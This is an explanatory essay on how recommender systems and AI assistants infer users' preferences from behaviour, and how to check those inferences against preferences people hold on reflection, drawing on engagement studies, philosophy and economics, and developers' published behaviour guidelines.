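# Checking what AI systems infer about users' preferences against the preferences users hold on reflection

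## What AI systems infer from behaviour, and why the inference needs a check

Recommender systems choose the videos, posts and products that people see online, and AI assistants answer requests in conversation. Both act on an estimate of what each person wants. Few people describe their wishes to a machine in detail, so the estimate comes mostly from behaviour, such as what they click, how long they watch and which answers they rate well. Checking this estimate means comparing it with what the same person prefers after learning the relevant facts, weighing the drawbacks of each option and having time to reconsider.

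Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, gives a hypothetical case. Doctors are testing a friend of yours for a grave illness. You spend two weeks reading about the disease, watching videos that explain it and clicking on news of possible cures. The results are reassuring, and you both move on. Your feed may keep showing you content about the illness for months, because your behaviour in those two weeks looked like a keen interest in the subject.

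Real users describe something similar. *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) profiles Amy Russell, who learned from TikTok videos that she might have ADHD. She went to a doctor and got a diagnosis, which she says changed her life for the better. Afterwards, she could not get the ADHD videos off her feed, even though she scrolled past them. TikTok's estimate of her interests had probably been right for a while before it went out of date.

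### From watching to a predicted preference

A platform first logs engagement, meaning behaviour it can record, such as clicks, watch time, replies, likes and return visits. A model learns from all users' logs which people behave alike and which items attract the same people. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes what typically follows on large platforms. A quick, rough method retrieves a set of candidate items. A heavier model then scores each candidate, usually with a weighted sum of predicted engagement, predicted survey answers and the outputs of classifiers that enforce the platform's policies. A last pass reorders the list, for instance so that consecutive items differ.

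The engagement part of the score has a simple form:

score(user, item) = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take a given action on this item, and each w is a weight that the platform picks. X, formerly Twitter, documents a formula of this kind for its main feed. It released the ranking code in January 2026, according to the trade outlet PPC Land. Some of the actions count against an item. The Knight First Amendment Institute found that an earlier formula, from before the name change, put a high weight on predicted negative feedback such as pressing "not interested".

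An example with invented numbers shows how the worried friend ends up with months of illness videos. Suppose finishing a video has weight 1 and pressing "not interested" has weight −10. After two weeks of anxious viewing, the model predicts a 60% chance that the viewer finishes a video about the illness and a 2% chance that they press "not interested", so the video scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A cooking video with chances of 35% and 0.2% scores 0.33, so the illness video ranks higher. The score doesn't include the viewer's reason for watching. People finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they want to check whether it is true, and Trattner points out that watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons. The viewer now sees more illness videos and finishes some of them out of unease, which adds to the log the model uses for its next prediction.

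An experiment on TikTok gives an idea of how much watching counts compared with what a person says. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026), software agents ran 30 new accounts for a week in January 2026. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for expressions of distress ("I feel depressed and lonely") and half searched for help ("depression help"). After that, the agents stopped searching and scrolled through 40 videos a day. Some watched every mental health video for an extra 25 seconds, some skipped those videos and lingered on everything else, and some watched every video for six to eight seconds.

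Mental health videos came to fill about 45% of the feed on accounts that lingered on them, 11–13% on accounts that skipped them, and roughly 16–20% on accounts that treated all videos alike. The first search hardly changed these shares, but it did affect which mental health videos the lingering accounts got. Those that had first searched for help got more supportive than potentially harmful videos, and those that had first voiced distress got the reverse.

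The study's labels came from a language model whose agreement with a human annotator was only moderate. Every account began with a mental health search, so the study has no baseline for how many such videos TikTok would show a new user who had never searched for them, and the 11–13% does not isolate the lasting effect of one search. The large gap between 45% and 11–13% does not depend on that baseline.

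Skipping a video also seems to affect recommendations less than watching one does. The Washington Post collected the viewing histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users, covering 14.8 million videos, and compared how many videos on a topic each user got in the 50 before and the 50 after a given video. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it took an average of 1.3 skips to cancel the effect of watching one full video about cats or politics, and 2.2 skips for mental health. TikTok called the method incomplete and said it did not reflect how its recommendations work. The data are observational, so some of the difference may come from other things users did around the same time.

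### How an assistant forms its estimate

An assistant built on a large language model has more evidence of users' preferences because people write to it in sentences. It estimates those preferences in several ways.

Ratings are the kind of evidence most similar to clicks. A developer shows people two answers to the same request and records which one they pick. The developer then trains a separate model to give every answer a score r, such that the probability of picking answer A over answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), and adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly. The scores mainly estimate what raters in general pick and contain little or no information about the person now using the assistant.

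Edits are more personal. When a user rewrites a draft, a system can treat the revision as the better version. Knowing what to generalise from the change is harder. A user who cuts an email to half its length may like brevity, or may have had to fit the text into a form with a word limit.

An assistant can use chat history without computing a score. The model receives the earlier conversation along with the new request, and its answer depends on both. Some assistants also store memories, which are short notes on the user, such as "vegetarian" or "prefers British spelling", that the software adds to later conversations. After two weeks of questions about biopsies from the patient's friend, an assistant could store a note like "worried about having cancer". The note would be false, and it may affect answers about diet, travel or insurance long after the good news. Because it is in words, the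 user can read and delete it if the product allows that, which nobody can do with a weight inside a ranking model.

### Four kinds of preference

"What the user wants" can mean several things. The table lists four of them and applies each to the opening case, with some details added.

| Kind | Meaning | In the case of the worried friend |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed preference | A preference read off from what a person chose or did among the options they had | During those two weeks, illness videos over the other videos on offer |
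| Inferred preference | What a system concludes a user wants, whether it holds this as a score, a profile, a stored memory or a ranking | A strong and lasting interest in the illness, including videos of kinds the viewer never opened |
| Stated preference | A preference a person reports when asked, with or without reflection | "No more health videos, ever", in reply to a pop-up question in week four |
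| Considered preference | What a person prefers when informed, aware of the trade-offs and given time to revise | Keep the local newspaper's health reporting, drop the unsolicited videos about miracle treatments |

The viewer's revealed preference was real, but it was limited to two weeks and a particular menu. Most of the error came from the system's inference that the preference would also hold in later months and for other items. The viewer's answer to the pop-up question corrected this error but introduced another, because the viewer answered in irritation and did not know that blocking the topic would also remove reporting they valued. The viewer distinguished the subject from the style of coverage only after learning this and after some days had passed.

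Lazar and colleagues define considered preferences slightly more strictly, as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and sufficient self-control. Others use "reflective preference" for much the same idea. Philosophers disagree about how much reflection is needed and whose standards govern it, but the rough definition is enough to show why behaviour alone cannot substitute for considered preferences.

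Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016), in *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, argued for asking people as well as watching them. They complained that their field had come to prefer behavioural data to ratings and surveys, and to ignore what users said whenever it disagreed with what they did. They acknowledged that behavioural data are plentiful, require no effort from users and predict future behaviour very well, and that a researcher with experience at Netflix had judged such data better than explicit ratings "almost always". But they also recalled a remark by Neil Hunt of Netflix that the company's key measure, people watching films, could not be used to distinguish a user who got value from the service from one who was addicted to it.

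A user who says one thing and does another may not understand their own desires, in which case a system does well to ignore the words and follow the behaviour. Or the user may be unhappy with the behaviour and want to change it, in which case following it entrenches the problem. The two cases call for different responses, even though the clicks can be identical. Later work formalised this distinction mathematically in two quite different ways.

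### The same behaviour fits many preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who already knows everything a person would do in every situation, so further watching would add nothing. The observer tries to split this behaviour into a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a "planner", which turns those values into actions and contains all of the person's rationality, biases and lapses. Any pair that produces the observed behaviour is a candidate explanation.

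Suppose a viewer can pick an illness video or a cooking video each evening and always picks the illness video. At least four explanations fit this behaviour.

| Explanation | Value of illness video | Value of cooking video | How the viewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the more valuable video |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Picks the less valuable video |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Picks the illness video whatever the values |
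| Worried | 0 | 1 | Picks the more valuable video except when anxious, and has been anxious every evening |

All four accounts predict the same choice every evening, but they differ on what would help the viewer: more illness videos if the viewer is rational, cooking videos if perverse or worried, and nothing in particular if indifferent. The general theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is one line, since one can always posit a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour anyway.

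Most of the paper explains why an observer cannot rule out the perverse viewer, however far-fetched, by choosing the simplest explanation. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Given the behaviour, a few instructions are enough to construct the rational, the perverse or the indifferent explanation. Turning any explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one on the values and one on the planner, so a reward function and its exact negative are about equally simple. The explanation that a sensible human observer would give has to specify when anxiety strikes, how strongly and in whom, so Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer than its degenerate rivals. This last claim is a conjecture with supporting reasons, and the formal results also assume a "reasonable" programming language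 in which the basic operations are short.

Observers can rule out the perverse viewer because they already believe that people don't systematically choose what they value least. No amount of viewing data can supply that belief. The paper calls such beliefs "normative assumptions" and notes that humans must share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. Economists who infer preferences from choices assume that people choose what they prefer. The formula for ratings given earlier relies on a milder assumption, that people usually pick the better answer and err at random. Real errors are often systematic, and in those cases the formula treats a repeated mistake as a preference.

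The same point applies to a check, because what a person says after reflection is also behaviour, and one could explain it away by assuming a perverse enough planner. Using considered preferences as a check therefore requires assuming that people's informed, unhurried answers are better evidence of what they want than their clicks are. That assumption is plausible and easy to state openly, which is better than leaving it implicit in a ranking formula. It still calls for caution because, according to the paper, people's assessments of their own values shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

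### One user, two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give up some of this generality and assume one particular human flaw. They describe a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A considerate host might refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping the host takes it away, even though they would have welcomed more salad.

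In their model, each user consists of an impulsive self and a deliberate self, and only the deliberate self's preferences count as the user's own. The platform shows one item after another. Each item gives the deliberate self an average value v for as long as that self still wants to be there. With each item, the user also forgoes W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each item, the deliberate self wants another with probability q. With probability p, the "moreishness" of the content, an item grips the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

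A visit therefore has two phases. The deliberate self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W on each. Then it is done, but the impulsive self may keep going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives

expected length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the second quantity would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The results below use v = 2 and W = 1.

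| q (lasting interest) | p (moreishness) | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With lasting interest (q) fixed at 0.8, a platform that makes its content increasingly moreish sees visits grow from 5 items to 10, while the value to the user falls from 5 to zero. If the content becomes any more moreish, the user quits. The paper proves in general that when content differs only in moreishness, the setting with the most engagement leaves the user with zero value. A platform that instead raises lasting interest from 0.8 to 0.9, with no moreishness, doubles the value to the user. Its visits are also 10 items long, so visit length alone doesn't distinguish the two platforms.

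The platform in the model aims only to make its users better off, but it goes wrong because it treats long visits as a sign of value. Engagement can still be some evidence of value. If more gripping content is also somewhat more valuable to the deliberate self, engagement and value can rise together up to a point before they diverge. A platform has to know its content well to tell whether it has passed that point.

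The model is deliberately simple. It treats items as independent draws from a fixed distribution and assumes that the deliberate self correctly predicts how long the impulsive self will stay. It also stipulates that the deliberate self represents the user. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must supply, and some people would sometimes side with the impulsive self.

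### What a check has to establish

A check should establish for which users, items and purposes the inferred preference agrees with the one the user holds on reflection, and how closely.

Each part of the question matters. A system may infer most users' preferences well but misread users who are going through a bad fortnight, and an average over all users would hide those errors. It may also be right about salad and wrong about chips or, for the worried friend, right about the newspaper and wrong about the miracle cures. The purpose matters because an estimate that works well enough for tonight's feed can be a poor basis for a memory that an assistant keeps for a year. The answer to "by how much" should be a quantity, such as how often the system and the person would rank two options in the same order, because some disagreement is certain and a yes or no would be of little use.

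Predicting the next click well does not answer this question. All four explanations of the illness videos predict the viewer's choice perfectly, but three are wrong about what the viewer values or how they decide. Similarly, a model could exactly forecast visits of 10 items on both platforms above without detecting that one of them gives its users nothing.

High accuracy may even come from learning users' impulses rather than their considered preferences. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than deliberate judgements because they are more frequent and more uniform across people, so a system trained to predict behaviour learns mostly from them. The paper sets out a framework and does not test how large the effect is. If the argument is right, a recommender could improve on every standard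 measure of accuracy while getting worse at inferring what users want on reflection. Its recommendations can also change what users want, and accuracy scores on past clicks would not detect this.

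## Deciding what counts as a considered preference

Anyone who wants to check a system's inference about a person's preference must first decide what would show it to be right or wrong. "What the person prefers on reflection" is too loose a standard. Reflecting can mean learning the facts, trying the alternatives, waiting for a mood to pass or asking whether one is glad to have the desire, and the same person may give a different answer after each of these.

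Whether an inferred preference matches a considered one can depend on the standard for "considered". Suppose a bus driver watches true-crime videos for an hour most nights, and a recommender concludes that he wants more of them. If knowing the facts is enough, the recommender is right, because the driver still wants to watch after learning how much sleep he loses. If the standard is his opinion of the habit, the recommender is wrong, because he tells a friend he isn't glad to have it. It is also wrong if the standard is what he prefers after trying an alternative, because he spends a month reading novels instead and likes them better. It is partly right if the standard is what he plans in advance, because on a Sunday morning he schedules two nights of videos and five of novels for the coming week. Whoever runs the check should pick the standard before seeing any results, because afterwards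 it is tempting to pick the one that gives the answer they want.

### What people would want with all the facts

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), distinguished a person's "manifest" preferences from their "true" ones. Manifest preferences show up in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to choosing well.

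The philosopher Richard Brandt came closer to describing a procedure. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he imagined a person bringing the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and when they bear on the choice, without anyone using praise, authority or rewards to influence the result. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy" and counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. He thought some desires would fade, such as those that came from false beliefs or a few untypical experiences. The person needed only the facts available from the science and public evidence of the day.

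In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual, uninformed self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

Following Railton, a check should ask a user who has read the briefing what he would want his feed to offer him on an ordinary weeknight, rather than what he feels like watching now. A bus driver who knew every fact would also know how each true-crime story ends, and might not care to watch any of them. That would be little help in deciding what to show the actual driver, who doesn't know the endings.

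A procedure can supply neutral wording, time to think and some of the facts, but not all of them, and David Sobel and Connie Rosati have both argued that no single person could take them all in anyway. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) starts from the premise that comparing two lives fairly requires knowing what each is like from the inside, which reports alone cannot convey. A fully informed person would therefore have to live both. If they lived one after the other, the first would change how they experienced the second. For example, someone who has seen the wider world can never experience Amish life as a person who knows nothing else does. If they instead forgot each life before starting the next and recovered all the memories at the end, it is unclear why anyone should trust their judgement after such a process.

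In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Rosati adds that appreciating a life takes a certain temperament, and that different lives require temperaments one person can't combine. A being that could appreciate them all would be so unlike the original person that its preferences might have no authority over that person's. Railton's wording avoids part of this objection, since the informed self only advises and need not enjoy the life it recommends, but it doesn't show that such an adviser is possible.

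These objections are strongest when people are choosing between whole lives. Someone choosing between two video feeds doesn't need to have lived another kind of life, and a check can include only the facts that might plausibly change that choice. But the result is then a preference given certain facts, and the people who select and present those facts influence it. J. David Velleman pointed out in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that the same fact can come as a number, a story or a picture, each of which may move a person differently, so "vividly informed" does not describe a single condition. A practical compromise is to keep adding relevant facts, in more than one form, until people's answers stop changing.

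### Being glad of what one wants

Facts did not change the driver's wish to watch, but he still disapproved of it. Harry Frankfurt gave the standard account of this kind of conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as take a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. He was most interested in cases where a person wants a particular first-order desire to move them to act. His unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to determine what he does, whereas his willing addict has the same craving and is happy to be moved by it. The two may behave identically, so a log of their behaviour would not distinguish them.

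Applying this standard requires showing people a description of what they seem to want and asking whether they would keep that desire if they could choose. The question is easy to ask and doesn't require a list of facts.

Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) asks why a second-order desire should settle what a person really wants, since it is one more desire and the person might have a third-order desire to be rid of it. Frankfurt replies that a person can identify with a desire so decisively that questions about higher-order desires no longer have a point. That describes some people well, but many others never commit so firmly.

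People also sometimes disown a desire because they think others would look down on it. If the driver calls his habit shameful only because his sister does, his disapproval is no better guide to what he wants than his watching is. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking people in private, and they should ask for reasons. They should also separate whether people endorse a desire from what they want to happen to their preferences in future, which matters most when a system can change those preferences.

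### Having tried both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, regardless of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it. If they disagree, the majority decides.

Mill was ranking kinds of pleasure, not one person's tastes. Taken literally, his rule implies that the driver should read novels because most people who know both prefer them. A check of an individual's preferences has to let that person try each option and then choose. It can include a reasonably long trial period and vary which option comes first, but it cannot guarantee that the two trials are equally good, since the driver may pick a dull novel.

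The test also has a weakness that Mill partly recognized. He noticed that some people who know the higher pleasures go back to the lower ones, and he thought this was because they had lost their capacity for the higher. If a check adopted this explanation, the people running it could dismiss any judge whose answer they didn't like.

L. A. Paul raises a harder problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. Prospective parents cannot know beforehand what it will be like, and when they judge it afterwards, they may be using values that the experience itself gave them. Something similar could happen on a smaller scale to a person who talks to an AI companion every evening for a year. If they say at the end that they want to keep it, they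 may have discovered what they wanted all along, or the year of conversations may have changed what they want.

Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa reply in *Expecting the Unexpected* (2015) that people can learn a good deal from others who have already made the choice. Paul answers such replies by saying that statistics about other people don't tell me how the experience will be for me. She suggests that such choices are partly about whether I want to discover who I will become.

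Most choices between feeds are not transformative in this sense, and a month of novels is unlikely to change the driver that much. Still, a check that uses a trial should record the user's preference both before and after it. Paul's problem arises only if the two answers differ. That difference is itself a finding, and reporting only the later answer would hide it.

### When economists disregard a choice

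Economists have mostly wanted to avoid asking people to describe their inner lives. B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), keep choices as the evidence but drop the assumption that they are consistent. They describe each choice by the menu of options X and by the conditions d under which the person chooses, such as the time of day, the wording or which option is the default. C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose in that situation. An option x is "unambiguously chosen" over y when

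for every menu X that contains both x and y, and every condition d, y is not in C(X, d).

In words, the person never picks y when x is available. Suppose the driver also has celebrity gossip on offer and chooses as follows.

| Options | In bed, tired | On Sunday morning, planning the week |
|---|---|---|
| Novel or true crime | True crime | Novel |
| Novel or gossip | Novel | Novel |
| True crime or gossip | True crime | True crime |
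| All three | True crime | Novel |

He never picks gossip when anything else is available, so he unambiguously chooses both novels and true crime over gossip. His choices don't rank novels against true crime. Looking at more conditions can only remove rankings of this kind, so a thorough observer may be left with very few.

Discarding the choices made under one condition restores a ranking, but the ranking depends on which condition is discarded. Novels rank above true crime without the choices made in bed, and below it without the Sunday choices. Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard a choice when evidence other than the choice itself shows that the person misunderstood the situation. In their example, an American visitor to Britain looks left, sees no cars and steps into traffic coming from the right. That step doesn't show that the visitor wanted to be hit. A tired man who watches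 true crime knows what he is choosing, so this rule keeps his bedtime choices and doesn't settle whether he prefers true crime or novels.

John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian are more willing to discount behaviour as evidence of what people want. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008) lists five circumstances in which choices are likely to misrepresent a person's actual interests: the person chooses passively, faces a complex decision, has little experience of it, is a target of marketing, or has to weigh the present against the future. A late-night video feed can involve most of these at once, because videos start by themselves, advertisers pay for attention, and the viewer feels the lack of sleep the next morning.

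Their remedies include making people choose actively instead of accepting a default, watching what they settle on once they have experience, asking them directly and giving them information. They recommend combining several methods because each can mislead. Their list is most useful for deciding which inferences to check first, since an inference drawn mainly from autoplay is more likely to be wrong than one drawn from deliberate searches.

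Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to correcting choices for error. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), they argue that economists who do this picture each person as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They see no reason in psychology to think such an agent exists. They consider a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, the customer may find the cake more tempting when it is at the front, and this isn't a mistake in reasoning. Removing every error might therefore leave a preference that still depends on the layout.

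Daniel Hausman answered in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can ask what people would choose if they avoided certain mistakes without believing in a hidden agent. Bernheim and Rangel's method doesn't need a hidden agent either, because it doesn't assign a preference where a person's choices remain unresolved. But the objection does rule out the common assumption that a good enough procedure must find a preference. If the driver's answer still changes with the layout after he knows the facts and has had time to think, the check should record that he has no settled preference between the two.

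### Preferences that people form while answering

Questions can also create the preferences they are meant to measure. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) draws on more than two decades of experiments on this effect. In a typical experiment, people choose between an 8-in-9 chance of winning $4 and a 1-in-9 chance of winning $40. Most choose the likelier win. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, many of the same people put a higher price on the $40 bet. The usual explanation is that people focus on the prize when setting a price and on the odds when choosing. Gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino showed the same pattern.

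Neither answer is obviously the true one. A check could have the same problem if it asked some users to choose between two feeds and others to rate each feed out of ten.

Slovic thought the answers could still have value. In *Valuing Environmental Resources* (1993), he, Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein compared the person asking the questions to an architect rather than an archaeologist. On this view, the questioner helps people build a preference they can defend. One of the better ways to do this is to let people see and revise their own inconsistent choices.

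The forum post *One-step hypothetical preferences* takes a more cautious approach, proposing short questions that disturb the person as little as possible, so that the answers reflect the person's values and not the questioner's influence. It also allows questions about matters the person has never considered, but notes that the answers to these will depend more on phrasing and timing. The post treats that dependence as information because the answers do not vary randomly. A commenter worried that someone might answer an unfamiliar question more or less at random and later defend the answer to stay consistent.

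Both approaches are useful for a check, but they conflict, because giving people more help with thinking gives them better reasons for their answers and also gives the questioner more chances to steer them. Researchers can at least measure the steering by randomly assigning people to different question wordings and ways of answering. If a preference stays the same across these versions, it is not merely a product of one question.

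### What developers say their assistants should serve

Two large AI developers have published documents on how their assistants should behave, and both refer to what users want on reflection. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and conduct the company wants from its assistant, Claude. It asks Claude to attend to the user's immediate desires, the goals behind them, and standards the user might never think to mention. For instance, a user who asks for help with one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs without necessarily fixing them. But Claude should not assume too much about what people "really" want, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous.

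Anthropic's view of reliance is close to Frankfurt's. The company says acceptable reliance is the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be content never to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Anthropic also wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend for the value they get, not out of compulsion.

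The same passage warns against fostering engagement or reliance that is not in the person's "genuine interest". This is a separate standard from endorsement, since people can endorse things that are bad for them. The two standards will usually agree, but an auditor would need to know which takes precedence when they conflict.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions don't cover the situation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes the most relevant passage, which says the model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully. The model may point out that the user could regret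 an angry email, but it must not act on its own guess about where further thought would lead them as if they had already changed their mind.

A check needs to distinguish a person's considered preferences from an assistant's predictions of them. An assistant can try to predict what a person would prefer on reflection, just as it can try to predict their next request, but the prediction is still an inferred preference and can be wrong in the same ways as other inferences.

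Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes one of the document's examples, in which the model helps a user compare job offers. The model may use a priority the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it makes the assumption visible and lets the user correct it. In another example, which thezvi reproduces, a user who once said they were a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should not give them a partisan account, because stating an allegiance isn't a request for slanted news.

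A third example is a version of Frankfurt's conflict. A user tells the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. As thezvi explains the rule, the assistant checks with the user first, but places the order if they say they want it despite the earlier instruction. The latest explicit instruction therefore takes priority over the user's earlier wish to resist temptation. Thezvi thinks people should be able to make such commitments harder to override.

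OpenAI has taken a different approach to emotional attachment. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reported in 2025 that the company defines emotional reliance by signs of unhealthy attachment that could replace support from real people or interfere with daily life. Because this definition is based on the attachment's possible effects, it could apply even to a user who endorses the attachment after long reflection.

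These documents state aims and are not evidence of how the assistants behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its document, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI has admitted something similar about its current models. The passages on reflection also don't specify how much information or time the reflection needs, so an outsider testing an assistant against them would have to decide that.

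### Whether preferences are the right target at all

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that better measurement of preferences will not solve the main problem, because a preference only orders two options and leaves out why one is better. People work out their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty, health or beauty. A system that has learned only the ordering cannot tell how to extend it to new options. The driver may watch true crime because he likes puzzles or because he likes being frightened, and these reasons suggest quite different recommendations.

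People may also lack a preference between some options. The paper gives the example of a person who must either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may think neither option is better without thinking the two are equally good. Two experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, cited by Li (2026) in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, suggest that such gaps are real. About half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

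Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution. Informed preferences help when people change their minds because they have learned something or thought harder, since the later preference is better founded. They don't help when people change through drift, deliberate effort or adaptation to an addictive or oppressive environment, because nothing makes the new preference more rational than the old one. The researchers therefore propose that an assistant should follow standards for a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate, rather than simply try to satisfy its user's preferences. They accept preference matching for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can readily weigh cost against quality.

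The proposal is persuasive about the ultimate aim, but a check is still useful because an assistant that misreads its user fails by almost any standard of good assistance. The proposal also replaces much of the original difficulty with the problem of deciding who takes part in the negotiation and what happens if they cannot agree. Its criticisms of preferences are more immediately useful, since they suggest that a check should ask for reasons along with choices, accept "I can't compare these" as an answer and avoid applying a result from one context to another.

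### A definition that a check can test

In a check, a person's preference for one option over another in a given context counts as considered if it meets four conditions.

| Condition | How to test it | What counts as failing |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | Disclose the facts that could change the choice, then ask the person to explain them | The person misunderstands a fact, or one more relevant fact reverses the choice |
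| Aware of the trade-offs | Show what each option costs in terms of something else the person values | The person drops the option once its cost is clear |
| Stable on return | Ask again later, in different words and without a reminder of the first answer | The answer changes although neither the facts nor the person's circumstances have |
| Endorsed when shown back | State the preference in plain words and invite the person to correct or reject it | The person disowns it or rewrites it substantially |

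The driver might pass all four with a statement like "true crime on two nights a week, and nothing that plays by itself after eleven". The recommender's inference that he wants more true crime would then be wrong in a specific way that could be corrected.

The second round of questions should come before the person sees the summary, since people who have just read a statement of their views may repeat it to seem consistent. People may also agree with the summary out of politeness. Their agreement means nothing if they would have accepted the opposite statement just as readily, so a careful check includes some statements they are expected to reject.

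A preference that fails a condition should count as a finding rather than as missing data. If the driver's answers change from week to week for no apparent reason, the correct finding is that he has no settled preference on the matter, and a system that confidently attributes one to him is mistaken.

The definition combines parts of the rival accounts without deciding between them. It does not imply that satisfying a considered preference is good for the person. Harsanyi's and Railton's accounts were meant to establish that claim, and the objections of Sobel and Rosati put it in doubt. Harsanyi also excluded preferences that come from malice or envy when he added up the good of society. The definition allows them, so a person can have a considered preference for seeing a rival humiliated, and a platform would need some other reason to refuse to serve it.

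What a person prefers on reflection also depends on which options they consider. Lazar and colleagues note that many people who complain about outrage online engage with it anyway, possibly because they lack good alternatives. Someone who has only known outrage-filled feeds may have learned to expect nothing else, and their preference among such feeds could still be informed, stable and sincerely endorsed. Offering options that the platform doesn't currently provide would help, but somebody has to think of them, and no rule determines when the range of options is wide enough.

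How long to wait before the second round is also partly a matter of judgement. A two-day gap may detect little more than a passing mood, while a year gives the person time to change for good reasons, in which case a different answer doesn't show that the original was unconsidered. If an experience has changed what the person cares about, as in Paul's cases, the definition yields one considered preference for the earlier date and another for the later, but doesn't determine which the system should have inferred.

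## Running an informed trade-off choice

Researchers can test whether people keep a preference once they know the relevant facts and what they would have to give up for it. They tell people what each option leads to, then have them choose between options that each have a drawback. Economists call a series of such questions a discrete choice experiment and have long used it to estimate, for example, how travellers weigh the cost of a trip against its length. In a check on a recommender, the options are feeds, and researchers want to learn how much of one thing a user would give up for another.

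A platform's logs rarely show how users would trade one quality of a post for another. If the most entertaining posts are also the ones people most often regret watching, the logs show that users take the two together. They don't show whether users would accept slightly less entertainment for far less regret, because the platform never offered that choice. Researchers who design the options themselves can vary entertainment and regret separately.

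### The procedure

Researchers first need to find out what users care about, and the safest way is to ask some of them open-ended questions before writing the trade-off questions. A list based on the platform's own measurements will leave out whatever the platform doesn't measure. Suppose users of a video app mention how entertaining the feed is, how many posts they later regret watching, how much sleep they lose, how much local news they get and how often their friends appear. If each of these can be low, medium or high, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible feeds and 29,403 possible pairs to compare. Researchers therefore pick a few dozen pairs in which each attribute varies independently of the others, and give each person some of them. With so few pairs, they can usually estimate the effect of each attribute alone but not of combinations, such as regret mattering more to people who are also short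 of sleep. If they suspect that a combination matters, they have to add pairs that test for it.

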